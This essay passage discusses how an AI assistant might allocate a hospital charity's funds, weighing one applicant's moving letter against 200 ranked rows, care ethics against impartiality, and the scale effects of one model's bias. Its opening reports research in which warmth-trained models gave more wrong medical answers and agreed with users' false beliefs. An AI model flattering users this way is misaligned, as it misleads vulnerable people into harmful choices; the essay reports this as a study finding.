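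Making a model kinder can also make it less accurate. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. On tasks such as answering medical questions and rejecting conspiracy theories, the warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Similar training in a colder style did not have this effect, so the warmth itself seems to have been responsible. A sad user who asks a medical question may therefore get sympathy and a wrong answer, and may take the wrong medicine before discovering the mistake.

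This counts against the simplest form of the care proposal, which would train models to respond as a sympathetic friend does, but not against Noddings's account, in which a good carer tries to find out what someone needs. A nurse who comforts a frightened patient by lying about his medicine has not cared for him well.

### One letter and two hundred rows

Suppose a hospital charity has $100,000 and 201 applicants. Every treatment costs $5,000, so the charity can pay for twenty. An AI assistant has a table showing how many months of healthy life 200 of the applicants would each gain from treatment. It has the same figure for the other applicant, Elena, along with a letter in which she describes her pain and her wish to see her daughter start school. Treatment would give her twelve more healthy months, which ranks her 35th. The patient ranked twentieth would gain eighteen.

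Under an impartial policy, the charity pays for the first twenty patients, and Elena gets nothing. If the assistant gave her the twentieth place because of her letter, she would gain twelve months and another patient would lose eighteen. That patient might have a daughter too, but the table doesn't record patients' children. An impartial charity could consider more than months, for example by giving priority to the youngest or the sickest, as long as it applied the same rule to everyone.

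A care-based policy starts with Elena, because she is the one who asked. The assistant would find out what she most needs and whether anything else could help, such as a drug trial, better pain relief or a cheaper clinic. On Noddings's view, it might also pay for her treatment. But care ethicists disagree about this too. Tronto would want to know who among the 200 was too ill to write, so an assistant that followed her might worry most about the people whose rows have the least information. Held would let justice decide how to divide the money.

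Whether an assistant considers outcomes separately or together could affect its answer. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose various sums. When a model rated each sum separately, its ratings barely grew with the amount. When it rated them all together, they grew almost in proportion. For the two models that did both, a power curve with an exponent of roughly 0.2 fitted the separate ratings, and one of around 0.95 fitted the joint ratings. At those exponents, a sum 200 times as large would be rated about three times as good when judged separately and about 150 times as good when judged jointly.

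In this experiment, most of the models chose between sums of money more sensibly than they rated them. Nobody has repeated it with patients, but it suggests a simple precaution. The charity could enter Elena in the table as row 201 and have the assistant compare all the applicants together, instead of first asking it how much her letter matters.

A mixed policy uses the letter as evidence. Suppose Elena mentions that her disease has progressed, and that treatment would now gain her 24 months. If her doctor confirms this, she moves up to eleventh place. But the other rows may be out of date too. If one in ten is, twenty people are in the wrong place in the queue because of changes they haven't reported. The assistant should therefore check for similar changes among patients near the cut-off, perhaps those between fifteenth and fortieth. When two patients are too close to rank, it could refer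 the choice to a person, as Eckersley suggested. It would then divide the money by the charity's rule and write Elena a kind, truthful reply that includes any other help it has found.

I think the mixed policy is clearly the best of the three, though it takes more time. A badly designed version could also slide back into favouritism, because the assistant that writes a gentle reply to Elena has just read several paragraphs about her pain. A designer could guard against this by fixing the ranking before the assistant starts writing. She should also check which facts the assistant takes from the letter, since Lukk's models gave very different sums to people who explained the same need in different ways.

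If the assistant works for Elena instead of the charity, it should help her write the most persuasive honest letter she can, much as a lawyer argues for her client. It should leave the other 200 to the charity, because whoever divides the money has the duty to be impartial.

### One policy across millions of decisions

A charity officer who gives Elena the twentieth place makes one questionable decision, and a colleague might have decided otherwise. Developers can install the same model in thousands of charities, where it will repeat the same bias each time. Suppose a thousand officers each favour some group by $121, in random directions. Across all their decisions, the average bias would be about $4. A single model with a $121 bias would apply it to every decision, so over a million decisions the disfavoured group would receive $121 million less. Real officers often share biases, so their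 biases would cancel out less than in this example.

People also adapt to a policy once it is widely used. If moving letters work, applicants will learn to send them, and a chatbot will write one in seconds. Once 150 of the 201 applicants have one, the letters will do little to identify who needs help most, and they will mainly hurt the 51 people who did not know to send one. A policy based only on facts a doctor can confirm gives applicants less reason to send such letters.

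Uniformity is also a problem for the impartial policy. Suppose a man with a rare disease applies to ten charities. If ten officers judge his case independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one charity will pay is about 65 percent. If all ten charities use the same model and it undervalues his treatment, all ten will refuse him. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raise a similar concern about hiring software that shuts the same applicants out of many jobs. Charities could use different rules, or set aside part of the money for a lottery among patients who narrowly miss the cut-off.

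Someone must also choose the rule that the model applies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest taking a model's values from a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group who discuss a question before voting. They retrained a model to match the votes of a simulated assembly. But another language model played the assembly's members, six for each question, so the experiment tested a training method, not what citizens would choose. Like Taurek's islanders, real patients might well accept a ranking if they had to agree on it beforehand, though they would probably also want a way to report that they had got worse. Anthropic similarly advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them.

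A model is easier to test than a charity officer. The charity can give it the same 201 cases again with the letter attached to a different patient, and see whether the twenty names change. This wouldn't work with an officer, who would remember Elena. The charity should vary the wording and mix the test cases in with ordinary applications, because Lukk's models treated people most equally when the comparison was obvious.
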